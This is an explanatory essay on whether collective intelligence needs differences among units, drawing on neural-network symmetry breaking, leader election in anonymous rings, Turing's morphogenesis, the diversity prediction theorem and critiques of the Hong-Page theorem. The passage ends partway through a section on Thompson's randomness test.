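# Does collective intelligence require differences among its parts? Evidence from neural networks, brains and groups

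## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make judgements more accurately than its members do alone. Biologists study it in ant colonies and fish shoals, social scientists in crowds and teams, and engineers in groups of robots and software agents. Many of them hold that a group has this ability only if its members differ. Suppose a hundred advisers each estimate the cost of a bridge. If they are all copies of one adviser whose estimate is 20 per cent too high, their average is also 20 per cent too high. If instead some estimate too high and others too low, with no shared bias, their errors mostly cancel. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the pooled estimate equals that of a single estimate divided by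 the number of members. With a hundred advisers, the typical error is therefore about a tenth of a single adviser's.

The encyclopedia entry *Collective Intelligence* (Krause, 2026) makes the same point as a general condition, that adding members brings no advantage unless they gather information at least partly independently. But the copied advisers fail because they all make the same mistake, and copies need not do so. If the hundred copies inspected a hundred different stretches of the river bank, they would return with a hundred different reports. Whether they would then count as differing members depends on what "differ" means, and much of the disagreement over the claim comes from that ambiguity.

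Writers also differ in how strongly they state the claim. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) calls diversity "a key ingredient" of collective intelligence, which few people would dispute. Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026), in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, go much further. They compare ant colonies with a machine-learning method that averages many randomised decision trees, and propose a "universal principle" that identical agents reach the best collective result once randomness and "diversity-enforcing mechanisms" act on them. In a rival tradition, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) treats collective intelligence as a product of the connections among agents. Both views can be right, since connections may make similar units different.

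### Better than whom?

"Better than its members do alone" does not specify which member the group should be compared with. *Superminds Test* (2026), a proposal for measuring the collective intelligence of societies of AI agents, sets a strict standard in which the group's result must exceed that of its best member working in isolation. A crowd's average estimate can easily be more accurate than most members' estimates but less accurate than that of its one expert. A study that compares the group with its average member may therefore find collective intelligence that it would not find by comparing the group with its best member.

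Krause's definition requires members to collect information at least partly independently, process it through social interaction, and reach a solution in a way that no isolated individual could. This builds some difference in what members know into the term, so anyone who adopts the definition has already accepted a weak version of the claim. The broader definition leaves the question open.

Brains and artificial neural networks also count as collectives. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, consider the brain the standard example of an intelligent collective, because its neurons are individually unintelligent and its abilities lie in how they are connected. A brain trivially passes the test of outdoing its members (no neuron can recognise a face), so the interesting comparison for brains and networks is between systems whose parts differ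 more and systems whose parts differ less. What holds for a brain also need not hold for a colony. Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, proposes ant colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems only because the two handle information in similar ways, and does not claim that their dynamics are identical.

### Built-in and acquired difference

A unit is one element of a collective, such as a neuron, an ant, a person or a software agent. Heterogeneity, or diversity, means any difference among the units of one system. It includes the difference between a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and also the small variation among members of a single category. *How Heterogeneity Shapes Dynamics and Computation in the Brain* (Dahmen, Hutt and colleagues, 2025) calls this variation "within-type" heterogeneity when it occurs among neurons of one kind.

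The most important distinction is where a difference comes from. A built-in difference lies in what the units are, such as their thresholds, speed, skill or genes, and exists before they interact. An acquired difference develops among units of the same make-up, through noise, position, interaction or learning. Cells in an embryo, for example, share one genome and still take on different roles, as Watson and Levin point out. The ants in the model by Fokoué and colleagues are genetically identical, but they come to do different things because each responds to local cues partly at random and feedback then reinforces what it did. (Real worker ants are usually sisters that share only part of their genes, so treating them as identical is an idealisation.) Acquired differences don't require learning. *Pattern-Acquisition in Finite, Heterogenous, Delay-Coupled Swarms* (2015) mentions robots in a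 swarm that come to differ simply because their batteries run down at different rates.

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, formalize a similar distinction. They treat agents as players in a game where each sees only part of the situation. Two agents have the same structural type if swapping them, and relabelling the actions, observations and states to match, also swaps the expected rewards for every possible way the agents might behave. Agents of the same type can still act differently, because the test covers everything they could do, not just the behaviour they have settled on. But the type also depends on the game. Two identically built robots could be of different types if one always has the worse view, so structural type is somewhat broader than built-in difference.

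In living systems the line is hard to draw. *Evolution of heterogeneous perceptual limits and indifference in competitive foraging* raises the possibility that apparent noise in behaviour comes from unobserved differences between individuals. Repeated interaction and learning can also magnify small initial differences, a mechanism that *Collective motion diminishes, but variation between groups emerges* discusses for fish shoals that become different from one another. A large acquired difference may therefore have started as a tiny built-in one.

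### Four readings of "necessary"

People who agree that "collective intelligence needs difference" may be agreeing to quite different things.

The weakest version, the differentiation reading, is that units must come to differ at some point if they are to do different jobs. This is partly true by definition, since units with different jobs differ in what they do. The substantive question is whether perfectly interchangeable units can become different by themselves or need something to push them apart. A very slight random push would satisfy this reading.

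On the built-in reading, the units must differ in make-up before they start to interact, and a slight push during the work is not enough. One group of clones that divides up a task and outperforms its members would refute the built-in reading as a general rule, but not the differentiation reading.

The best-result reading allows that uniform groups can be collectively intelligent, but holds that on some tasks a mixed group reaches a standard that no uniform group can. In *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) defend the strong related claim that any distributed system that optimises its performance will become increasingly heterogeneous, up to a limit set by the demands of its environment. In their model, each agent's skill peaks at one point on a circle of possible operations and fades on either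 side, and the agents' pooled output has to cover a demand over the same circle. Different specialists therefore have something to do when a task calls for many kinds of operation, but may not when it calls for only one.

Last comes the universal reading, on which every kind of collective intelligence requires difference. Its range is wide. Pilgrim and colleagues count among the well-known forms:

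- the wisdom of the crowd, in which members pool independent opinions about the same thing
- collective sensing, in which they pool information about different things
- division of labour
- cultural learning, in which knowledge passes from member to member and can outlast all of them

An argument for one form of the claim does not carry over to the others. The averaging argument about the hundred advisers concerns errors, and errors don't obviously help explain why a tradition outlives the people who began it. The kind of difference also matters, because a master and an apprentice may differ only in what they have been told so far. The universal reading is the easiest of the four to refute, since one clear case of units that are alike in every relevant respect and still do better together would refute it.

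### Neural networks and gradient descent

Some of the strictest tests use artificial neural networks, because a programmer can make their units exactly alike. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers by way of many simple units. Suppose one has to estimate the rent of a flat from its floor area and its distance from a station. Between the input and the output sit the hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the floor area by one number and the distance by another, adds the two products, and puts the sum through a fixed rule. A common rule passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

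h = max(0, w₁ × area + w₂ × distance)

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are weights, or connection strengths, and every hidden unit has its own. A final unit combines the hidden units' outputs, again using weights, into an estimate of the rent.

The programmer does not choose good weights by hand. The network begins with starting weights, usually random ones (the choice of them is known as initialisation), and a training procedure then adjusts them. The usual procedure is gradient descent. The program runs the network on flats whose rents are already known and boils down the errors to one number, the loss. For every weight it calculates the slope, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed put. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

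new weight = old weight − step size × slope

and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The usual comparison is with a walker in fog who feels for the downward slope underfoot and follows it. Such a walker stops wherever the ground is level, and that need not be the bottom of the deepest valley.

After training, one hidden unit might respond mainly to large flats and another mainly to remote ones. This is specialisation, where different units do different parts of a task.

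Random starting weights are hard to classify as either built-in or acquired difference. They exist before training, as a built-in difference would, but the hidden units all follow the same rule and differ only in their connections, which are set by chance. They fit more naturally with acquired difference, as noise acting on units of the same make-up. Built-in difference in a network then means that units follow different rules, for example with different thresholds or speeds. Counting random weights as built-in would make the built-in reading of the claim much easier to defend.

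### Phase transitions and critical states

A phase transition is a change in the overall state of a system that happens when some condition passes a particular value. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) gives the example of a fridge magnet. Each of its many electrons behaves like a tiny magnet, and the fridge magnet sticks to the door because most of them line up. Above a critical temperature of several hundred degrees, the electrons point in all directions and the magnet falls off, though the electrons and the laws that govern them are the same as before. In animal groups, the condition can be crowding. *Heterogeneity for Flocking and Computation* (Montanari, Barioni and Motter, 2026) describes desert locusts that switch from moving individually to marching together when the swarm is dense enough and the insects keep touching each other.

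At the critical temperature, the magnet is on the border between order and disorder. Patches of aligned electrons form and dissolve at all sizes, and a small disturbance in one place can have effects far away. A system on such a border is in a critical state. For networks of neurons, the border usually lies between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself, and *Diversity improves performance in excitable networks* defines criticality as the transition point between inactive and active states. Roughly speaking, a network is in the critical state when each firing neuron sets off one other on average. If the average is lower, a signal fades, and if it is higher, the signal spreads through the network.

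The magnet also illustrates symmetry breaking, which Motter's *Converse Symmetry Breaking* defines as the case where a system's stable states do not inherit its symmetry. The physics favours neither north-up nor north-down, yet the cooled magnet settles into one of them. The broken symmetry in the magnet is between directions, and the electrons end up alike, but in a collective the relevant symmetry is among the units. Two units are interchangeable if swapping them would change nothing. Symmetry breaking is the process by which they stop being interchangeable, as when two identical ants take up different jobs.

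### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a proof can establish that difference is necessary, and only under the proof's assumptions. A theorem about units that follow a fixed rule without noise may not hold for ants, whose behavior is noisy. A simulation can show what changes when the amount of difference in a model varies, but how well the result applies to real systems depends on how accurately the model represents them.

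A controlled experiment that changes only a group's diversity gives good evidence of whether diversity helps or hurts performance, but weaker evidence that the group needs it. To show need, a researcher would have to remove every difference and find that the group fails, and even that result would apply only to one task and one way of organising the group. Success with identical units is more decisive, because it shows that differences are not necessary for that task.

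Outside a computer, though, nobody can remove every difference among the parts. Ariel, Ayali and colleagues (2022), in *Variability and Heterogeneity in Natural Swarms*, note that individuals in nature are never identical, and Dahmen and colleagues make the same point about neurons. Experiments on animals and people can therefore compare groups with more and less diversity, but cannot include a group with none.

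Observing brains and working teams can show only that diversity and performance are associated. If diverse teams do better, diversity may be the reason, or successful firms may attract a wider range of people, or the diverse teams may be larger. Similarly, neurons may vary because the brain works better that way, or because biology cannot grow billions of identical cells. A recording of the variation fits both explanations.

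## Proofs that identical units need something to tell them apart

The argument behind these proofs takes only a few lines. Suppose that several units follow the same rule, and that the rule is deterministic, so that a unit's present state and the input it receives fix its next state:

next state = F(state, input)

If two units start in the same state and receive the same input, F gives them the same next state. They stay identical as long as their inputs keep matching. What a unit does depends on its state, so during that time neither unit can do a job that the other is not also doing.

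A unit's inputs include messages from other units, so the argument applies only if the units have equivalent places in the group. It doesn't apply to the hundred copies of one adviser who each inspect a different stretch of river bank, because their inputs differ. It also doesn't apply if units start in different states, follow different rules, or follow a rule with an element of chance. Most of the theory is about how little difference or randomness is enough to tell units apart.

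### One training step with two hidden units

The smallest neural network in which the problem arises has two hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x) + a₂ tanh(w₂x)

The function tanh is S-shaped and maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each unit has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a. Swapping the two units together with their weights leaves f unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) state this property in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* for hidden layers of any width whose units share one rule.

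Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target. Gradient descent then needs these slopes:

slope for aᵢ = (f(x) − y) × tanh(wᵢx)

slope for wᵢ = (f(x) − y) × aᵢ × (1 − tanh²(wᵢx)) × x

Each unit's slopes depend on its own two weights, the input and the error that both units share. If all four weights start at 0.5 and the input and target are both 1, the output is 2 × 0.5 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.4621, which is 0.5379 too low. Each unit's slope is −0.5379 × 0.4621 = −0.2486 for the outgoing weight and −0.5379 × 0.5 × 0.7864 = −0.2115 for the incoming weight. With a step size of 0.1, both outgoing weights rise to 0.5249 and both incoming weights to 0.5212. The output improves to about 0.502, but the two units are still identical. More examples or a different target would not make them differ, because equal weights always give equal slopes.

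The table shows the same step from two other starting points, one where only the incoming weights differ and one where only the outgoing weights differ.

| Start | Unit | Slope for a | Slope for w | a after the step | w after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 0.5 | 1 | −0.2486 | −0.2115 | 0.5249 | 0.5212 |
| | 2 | −0.2486 | −0.2115 | 0.5249 | 0.5212 |
| w₂ = 0.51, the rest 0.5 | 1 | −0.2468 | −0.2100 | 0.5247 | 0.5210 |
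| | 2 | −0.2509 | −0.2080 | 0.5251 | 0.5308 |
| a₂ = 0.6, the rest 0.5 | 1 | −0.2272 | −0.1933 | 0.5227 | 0.5193 |
| | 2 | −0.2272 | −0.2320 | 0.6227 | 0.5232 |

When w₂ is 0.51, unit 2 produces a slightly larger signal, so its outgoing weight gets a larger correction, and the two outgoing weights, which began equal, end up about 0.0004 apart. When a₂ is 0.6, the two outgoing weights get the same correction, but each unit receives error in proportion to its outgoing weight, so the incoming weights get different corrections. Units that start with equal incoming weights therefore still develop different ones if their outgoing weights differ.

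These gaps are tiny, and they stay small on this task because two nearly identical units can fit a single example. Being identical is a handicap only when the task requires units that differ. Two identical units compute 2a tanh(wx), which one unit with a doubled outgoing weight could compute alone, and a thousand identical units would do no better. Suppose the output should be 1 when x is 1, and 0 when x is 2. One tanh unit can't do this, because its output only moves further from zero as x grows. Two different units can, for instance with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5, a₁ ≈ 2.80 and a₂ ≈ −3.67. Gradient descent from equal weights will never find that solution.

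Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the problem in 1985, alongside backpropagation, the efficient method of calculating slopes layer by layer. They kept the condition in: a network whose weights all start equal can never learn if the solution requires unequal weights. Their remedy was to start with small random weights. (Starting every weight at exactly zero is worse still in the two-unit network, since every slope is then zero and nothing moves at all.)

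Units in this network must start with different weights to specialise, but at some settings that is not sufficient. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, trained the same two-unit network, apart from constant scaling factors, on eight random examples with a very large step size of 2.7. Many runs that began with different units ended with identical ones. Others ended with mirror images, in which both weights of one unit were minus those of the other. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), mirror-image units add the same amount to the output, so a single unit could replace them, as it could replace two identical units. In some runs the weights grew without limit. The outcome was so sensitive to the starting weights that making two starts several thousand times closer only halved the chance that they would end differently.

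### Electing a leader on a ring

Computer scientists met the same obstacle in networks of processors. In leader election, exactly one processor must end up in the state "leader" and all the others in the state "not leader". In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that no deterministic program can elect a leader in a ring of processors that all run the same program and have no names or serial numbers.

The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof for processors that work in rounds. It uses induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and carries over from each round to the next.

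1. Before the first round all the processors are in the same state, because they run the same program and nothing else distinguishes them.
2. Suppose they are all in the same state after some round. In the next round they all send the same messages, since a processor's messages depend only on its state. They therefore all receive the same messages, do the same calculation and finish in the same state.
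3. They are therefore in the same state after every round. If one of them ever enters the state "leader", all of them do.

Telling the processors how many of them there are does not help, because they all learn the same number.

Angluin's own argument needs less symmetry. Itai and Rodeh retell it in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, using a ring of four processors in which opposite processors always match, though neighbours may differ. Whenever one processor concludes that it is the leader, the one opposite does too. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Angluin's general tool was the covering, an idea from topological graph theory. Roughly, a network covers a smaller one if it consists of several copies of the smaller network, joined so that no processor can determine from its surroundings which copy it belongs to.

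The same limit applies to processors without a common clock. Their messages may arrive at uneven times, but a program has to work for every possible timing, including a perfectly even one.

A difference in position can be enough for identical processors to choose a leader. In a star-shaped network, the central processor is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it, so it can become leader even though every processor runs the same program. Unique names also work, because the processors can compare them and make the one with the highest name leader. A name is a built-in difference, even if it has nothing to do with the processor's abilities.

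Private coin flips also work, and they need no difference in make-up. Itai and Rodeh give every processor an independent source of random numbers and let them all run the same program. When there are two processors, each flips a fair coin, and heads makes it a candidate. They then tell each other what they got. There are four equally likely outcomes:

- heads and tails, or tails and heads: there is one candidate, which becomes leader
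- two heads: both are still in the running, and they flip again
- two tails: there is no candidate, and they flip again

Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability ½, so the processors need two attempts on average. The chance that they are still undecided after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. In larger rings, each of the *a* remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a* and, if chosen, sends a token round the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. If there are several, only they go on to the next attempt. As the ring grows, the average number of attempts in Itai and Rodeh's method approaches about 2.44.

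With random coin flips, no number of attempts guarantees a result. The flips must also be independent. If two processors run the same pseudo-random generator from the same seed, they will always get the same flips, so the impossibility proof applies to them again.

Coin flips cannot make up for missing information either. Itai and Rodeh show that if the processors know nothing about the ring's size, no program that has to stop with a definite answer can find the size with any fixed chance of being right. In a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly behave exactly as a small ring would and stop with the small ring's answer. A processor that knows it is the only leader could measure the ring by sending a message round it, so the same limit applies to electing a leader. An estimate of the size that is correct to within a factor of two removes the difficulty.

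### When tiny irregularities are enough

All these proofs assume that the units are exactly alike, and no such units exist outside a computer. Whether this limits the proofs' relevance depends on whether small differences between units shrink or grow.

In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1952) asked how an early embryo, which is almost a perfect sphere, can become a horse. Chemical reactions and diffusion favour no direction, so a perfect sphere would stay a sphere for ever. His answer was that a real embryo always has small irregularities, which grow if the symmetrical state is unstable. He compared the embryo to a rod hanging from a point just above its centre of gravity. If a mouse climbs far enough up to make it top-heavy, the rod starts to swing.

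He worked through an example with two cells that each contain two chemicals, X and Y. If X and Y also stand for the concentrations, reactions in each cell produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, where a negative rate means the chemical is being used up. Each chemical also leaks from the cell with the higher concentration to the other, X at 0.5 times the difference in concentration and Y at 4.5 times. If every concentration is exactly 1, both reaction rates are zero, there is no net leakage, and the cells stay alike.

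Now suppose the first cell has X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the second has X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. In the first cell, reactions add X at the rate 0.18 and Y at the rate 0.22. Leakage removes X at 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 and Y at 4.5 × 0.04 = 0.18. The first cell therefore gains X at 0.12 and Y at 0.04, and the second loses them at the same rates. The first cell's excesses, 0.06 and 0.02, are growing at twice their own size per unit of time, which is exponential growth. At that rate, an excess of one millionth would become as large as the concentrations themselves in about seven units of time. Leakage alone would even the cells out, but here it helps drive them apart because Y suppresses X and leaks out much faster. Turing invented these reactions to keep the arithmetic easy, so the example shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that any embryo uses it.

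The reactions ensure that one cell ends up rich in X, and random irregularities determine which one. Those irregularities can't explain why the same side would end up rich in X every time. Turing noticed this problem in species where one of two mirror-image forms is much more common than the other, as with the position of the human heart. If neither the laws, the fertilised eggs nor the disturbances favoured left or right, both forms should be equally common. He suggested a slight but consistent bias, perhaps from molecules that themselves come in left- and right-handed versions, which must be strong enough to outweigh the random noise. Noise is therefore enough to give a group's members different jobs, but the group may need a consistent difference among them if particular members must always get particular jobs.

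*Isologous Diversification*, by Kaneko and Yomo, simulates cells that multiply, unlike Turing's two. Each cell contains a network of chemical reactions whose concentrations rise and fall in cycles, and all the cells share one well-stirred medium, so none has a better position than another. When a cell divides, its contents split almost equally between the daughters, with a random imbalance of at most about a thousandth of the total. In the main example, the cells cycle in step and divide together until there are eight. They then fall out of step, although their average contents are still equal. By 32 cells the averages also differ, and daughter cells inherit the differences. One group takes up more nutrient and divides faster.

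Kaneko and Yomo found that some imbalance at division was essential, but that its size did not matter, because even a tiny imbalance grew into the same mix of cell types. In *Robust and Irreversible Development in Cell Society*, Kaneko and Furusawa explain when cells begin to differ by a loss of stability. The cells stay alike despite small fluctuations until their number passes a threshold, after which the fluctuations grow. Very strong noise, however, prevented distinct types from forming in their model and slowed cell division.

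These models are abstract, and their reactions are not those of any particular organism. But Kaneko and Yomo cite a 1994 experiment in which the bacterium *E. coli*, growing in a well-stirred culture, developed into distinct types under one external condition. This suggests that cells can become different even when they share an environment. Small noise can also make identical units differ in artificial networks, as it does in ConstNet, an image classifier whose features all start out identical.

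### Which reading the proofs support

The proofs establish the differentiation reading only for tasks in which units have to do different things. Units that are exactly alike, in equivalent positions and without any source of chance, can't divide up the work. But being alike doesn't prevent them from all reaching the same answer, so the proofs do not support the universal reading.

The proofs don't support the built-in reading, and the coin-flipping processors are evidence against it as a general rule, because they elect a leader despite being identical and running identical programs. Position in a star can also make identical units differ, as can a tiny irregularity in an unstable system. Built-in differences may still matter elsewhere, for instance in some coupled oscillators that synchronize only when they are unlike. The proofs don't test the best-result reading either, because they compare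 groups that can divide up a task with groups that can't, and don't show whether a mixed group would then do the task better than a group of clones.

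## Theorems about the accuracy of diverse crowds

Several theorems compare the performance of diverse and uniform groups. Some deal with averaged guesses, and others with search, where members take turns improving a solution. Writers on management and politics often cite these theorems as mathematical proof that diverse groups do better. The most famous theorem, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, has drawn persistent criticism since 2014.

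### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose three people guess the weight of a parcel. It weighs 24 kilograms, and they guess 10, 20 and 45. Their average, the crowd's guess, is 25, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 14² = 196, 4² = 16 and 21² = 441, which average 217.67. The variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from the crowd's guess, is (15² + 5² + 20²) / 3 = 216.67. The three numbers fit together exactly:

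1 = 217.67 − 216.67

The diversity prediction theorem, which Page made well known, states that this works for any set of guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

To prove it, call a member's guess g, the crowd's guess c and the true value t. Each member's error has two parts:

g − t = (g − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(g − t)² = (g − c)² + 2(g − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

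Averaging over all members turns the left side into the average individual squared error and the first term on the right into the variance. The middle term vanishes, because c − t is the same for everyone and the distances g − c add up to zero. The last term is the crowd's squared error. The proof uses no probability, and the guesses need not be independent or unbiased, but the crowd's guess must be the mean. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that Francis Galton instead used the median in his study of guesses at the weight of an ox.

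A variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. *Wisdom of crowds* stresses that this is the theorem's only guarantee, and that the crowd may still do worse than most of its members. If four people correctly guess 24 for the parcel's weight and a fifth guesses 74, the crowd's guess is 34. Its squared error is 100, compared with an average of 500 for the members, but four of the five members did better than the crowd.

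More diversity does not always mean less error. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read the theorem that way because it subtracts the variance. That reading assumes that individual errors stay fixed as the spread grows, and they rarely do. If the guess of 45 becomes 60, the variance more than doubles to 466.67, but the average individual error also rises, to 502.67, and the crowd's squared error goes from 1 to 36. If the guesses become 5, 20 and 50 instead, the variance and the average individual error both rise by 133.33, so the crowd is exactly as accurate as before. Extra spread can also help. If three people all guess 20, the crowd's squared error is 16. If one of them switches to 32, the crowd's guess is exactly right, because the new guess is too high and offsets the two that are too low.

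Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a two-person example in which the variance more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger. He also criticises a lecture in which Page reasoned that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members are like-minded. The theorem doesn't imply this, since a diverse crowd can be badly wrong if its members' individual errors are large enough. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against choosing forecasters simply to maximise diversity.

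The theorem also applies to a crowd that loses its diversity. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) compares guesses before and after people influence one another, and derives that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. If the three guessers talk and all settle on 25, the variance falls to zero and the average individual error falls from 217.67 to 1, while the crowd's error stays at 1. The crowd is no less accurate without its diversity, and each member is now as accurate as the crowd. Only experiments can show whether real discussions leave the average guess unchanged.

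### Correlated errors

The diversity prediction theorem describes guesses that people have already made. To predict how accurate a crowd will be, we need an assumption about how its members' errors are related. Suppose each of N members has an error with mean zero and variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors have no linear relationship, and if r is 1, they are identical.

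The variance of the sum of the errors has two sources. Each member contributes s², which makes N × s² in total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of members contributes a covariance of r × s². Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the crowd's error:

s² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r)

The variance of the crowd's average is s²/N when members are independent (r = 0) and s², the same as for a single member, when r = 1. For values of r in between, adding members lowers the variance, but never below r × s². With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten members, 0.307 for a hundred and 0.3007 for a thousand. The hundred members have about the same variance as three independent ones. Reducing the correlation often helps more than adding members. Ten members with r = 0.1 have a variance of 0.19, which is lower than a crowd of any size can reach with r = 0.3.

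The formula also shows that more diversity does make a crowd more accurate on average, as in the popular reading of the diversity prediction theorem, if the members are individually as accurate as before. Under the same assumptions, the expected variance of the guesses is s² × (1 − 1/N) × (1 − r). If r falls while s² stays the same, this variance rises and the crowd's expected error falls by the same amount.

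The formula contains only the size of the members' errors and how those errors correlate. Averaging therefore needs members whose errors differ, but the members can all be of the same kind. The hundred copies of one adviser who each inspect a different stretch of river bank can have uncorrelated errors. An engineer and an accountant who both rely on the same faulty survey share its error, despite their different training. Members of different kinds may well make less similar mistakes, as builders of neural-network ensembles and groups of language models often hope, but the correlation has to be measured in each case.

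### Hong and Page's search model

Averaging works for questions whose answer is one number, but not for problems such as designing an engine. Hong and Page (2004) simulated such problems in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The possible solutions are 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent searches using a heuristic, or rule of thumb, made up of three different whole-number step lengths from 1 to 12. The agent (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four steps ahead of wherever it is, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Since the order of the steps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

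An agent's score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, and repeat the cycle until they reach a point where none of them can improve.

Hong and Page compared the highest-scoring agents with the same number of randomly chosen ones. They measured a group's diversity as the share of positions in which two agents' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in the group. The scores below are averages over 50 trials.

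| Group size | Longest step | Score of the best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of the best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random groups won in every setting, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". But the agents differed little in ability. In one run of the first setting, the best of all 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random ones 85.6, a gap of only 1.5 points. The group of the best scored 93.2 in that run, about six points more than its best member. That gain also depended on differences among its members, since ten copies of one agent working in relay would all get stuck at the same point.

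### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. Romaniega illustrates it with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The table shows which solution each of three solvers reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
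| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at b. If Solver 2 takes over there, it moves to c, and Solver 1 can then reach d. Together they find the best solution from every starting point. A second copy of Solver 1 wouldn't help, because it would get stuck at b too.

The theorem assumes that there is a finite set of solutions with one best, and a set of solvers with these properties:

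- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice in a row has the same effect as using it once.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one start.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves to a different one.
- Exactly one solver has the highest average score.

The theorem compares two teams of equal size. One is drawn at random from this set, with repeats allowed. The other consists of the individually highest-scoring solvers in a much larger pool drawn the same way. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are team and pool sizes for which the random team does better.

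The mathematician Abigail Thompson explained in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) why a random team can beat a team of the best solvers. Suppose each face of a die stands for one of six solvers, and Solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws give the random team, which will almost certainly include all six solvers (the chance that one is missing is about 1 in 1,500) and will therefore always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws give the pool from which the best team is picked. Solver 1 will almost certainly come up more than fifty times, so the fifty best members of the pool are all copies of Solver 1, and they fail wherever Solver 1 fails.

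### What Thompson and Romaniega object to

Thompson first showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. If solutions b and c have equal value, one solver may move from b to c and another from c to b. This satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet nobody gets from either one to the best solution, d. The theorem needs every solution to have a different value. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Daniel Kuehn dismissed Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and suggested a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega replies that breaking the tie between b and c still doesn't lead to d. This problem goes away if we assume that for every solution short of the best, some solver can find a strictly better one. Few people now dispute that the theorem can be repaired, but the repair strengthens Thompson's other complaint.

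The complaint is that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The random team is perfect because no member ever makes a solution worse and some member can always improve an imperfect one, while the team of the best consists of copies of one solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. Hong and Page introduced their result with an organisation that has 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 highest scorers and 20 people at random. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the highest scorers would be different people. The simulation comes closer, because its best agents at least differ from each other.

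The assumption about copies matters most to whether collective intelligence requires differences, because it rules out any benefit from a uniform group. Romaniega objects that a hundred Einsteins would divide the work and combine their findings. In the example with four solutions, solver 1 reaches d from half of the starting points. If ten identical copies of it each began at an independently chosen random start and kept the best result, they would miss d only once in 1,024 attempts on average, even though they differed only in where they began.

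Thompson and Romaniega also point out that the random team in the theorem generally contains the best solver, so it is unsurprising that the team beats copies of that solver. Romaniega mistakenly adds that no team without Solver 1 could outperform it in the four-solution example. Working together, Solvers 2 and 3 reach c from a, b and c, and average 0.81 against Solver 1's 0.75. Two weaker solvers working in relay can therefore beat any number of copies of a stronger one, if they get stuck in different places.

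Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", to show how much the choice of assumptions matters, not to make a claim about people. In his diverse group, one member makes one solution slightly worse, and the group stops whenever one member reverses another's move. These two assumptions are enough to make the diverse group sometimes get stuck, while the more able and less diverse group always succeeds. Even the able group needs members who differ, because exactly one of them can make progress on each unsolved case outside their common knowledge.

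The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation's results, which have to be judged separately because the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. An agent at the second-highest of the 2,000 points can improve only if the highest point is at most 20 steps ahead. On a random landscape, the chance of this is about 1 in 100. Otherwise every agent gets stuck there, which the theorem assumes can't happen.

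### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. To test this, she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which would be surprising if diversity caused the result.

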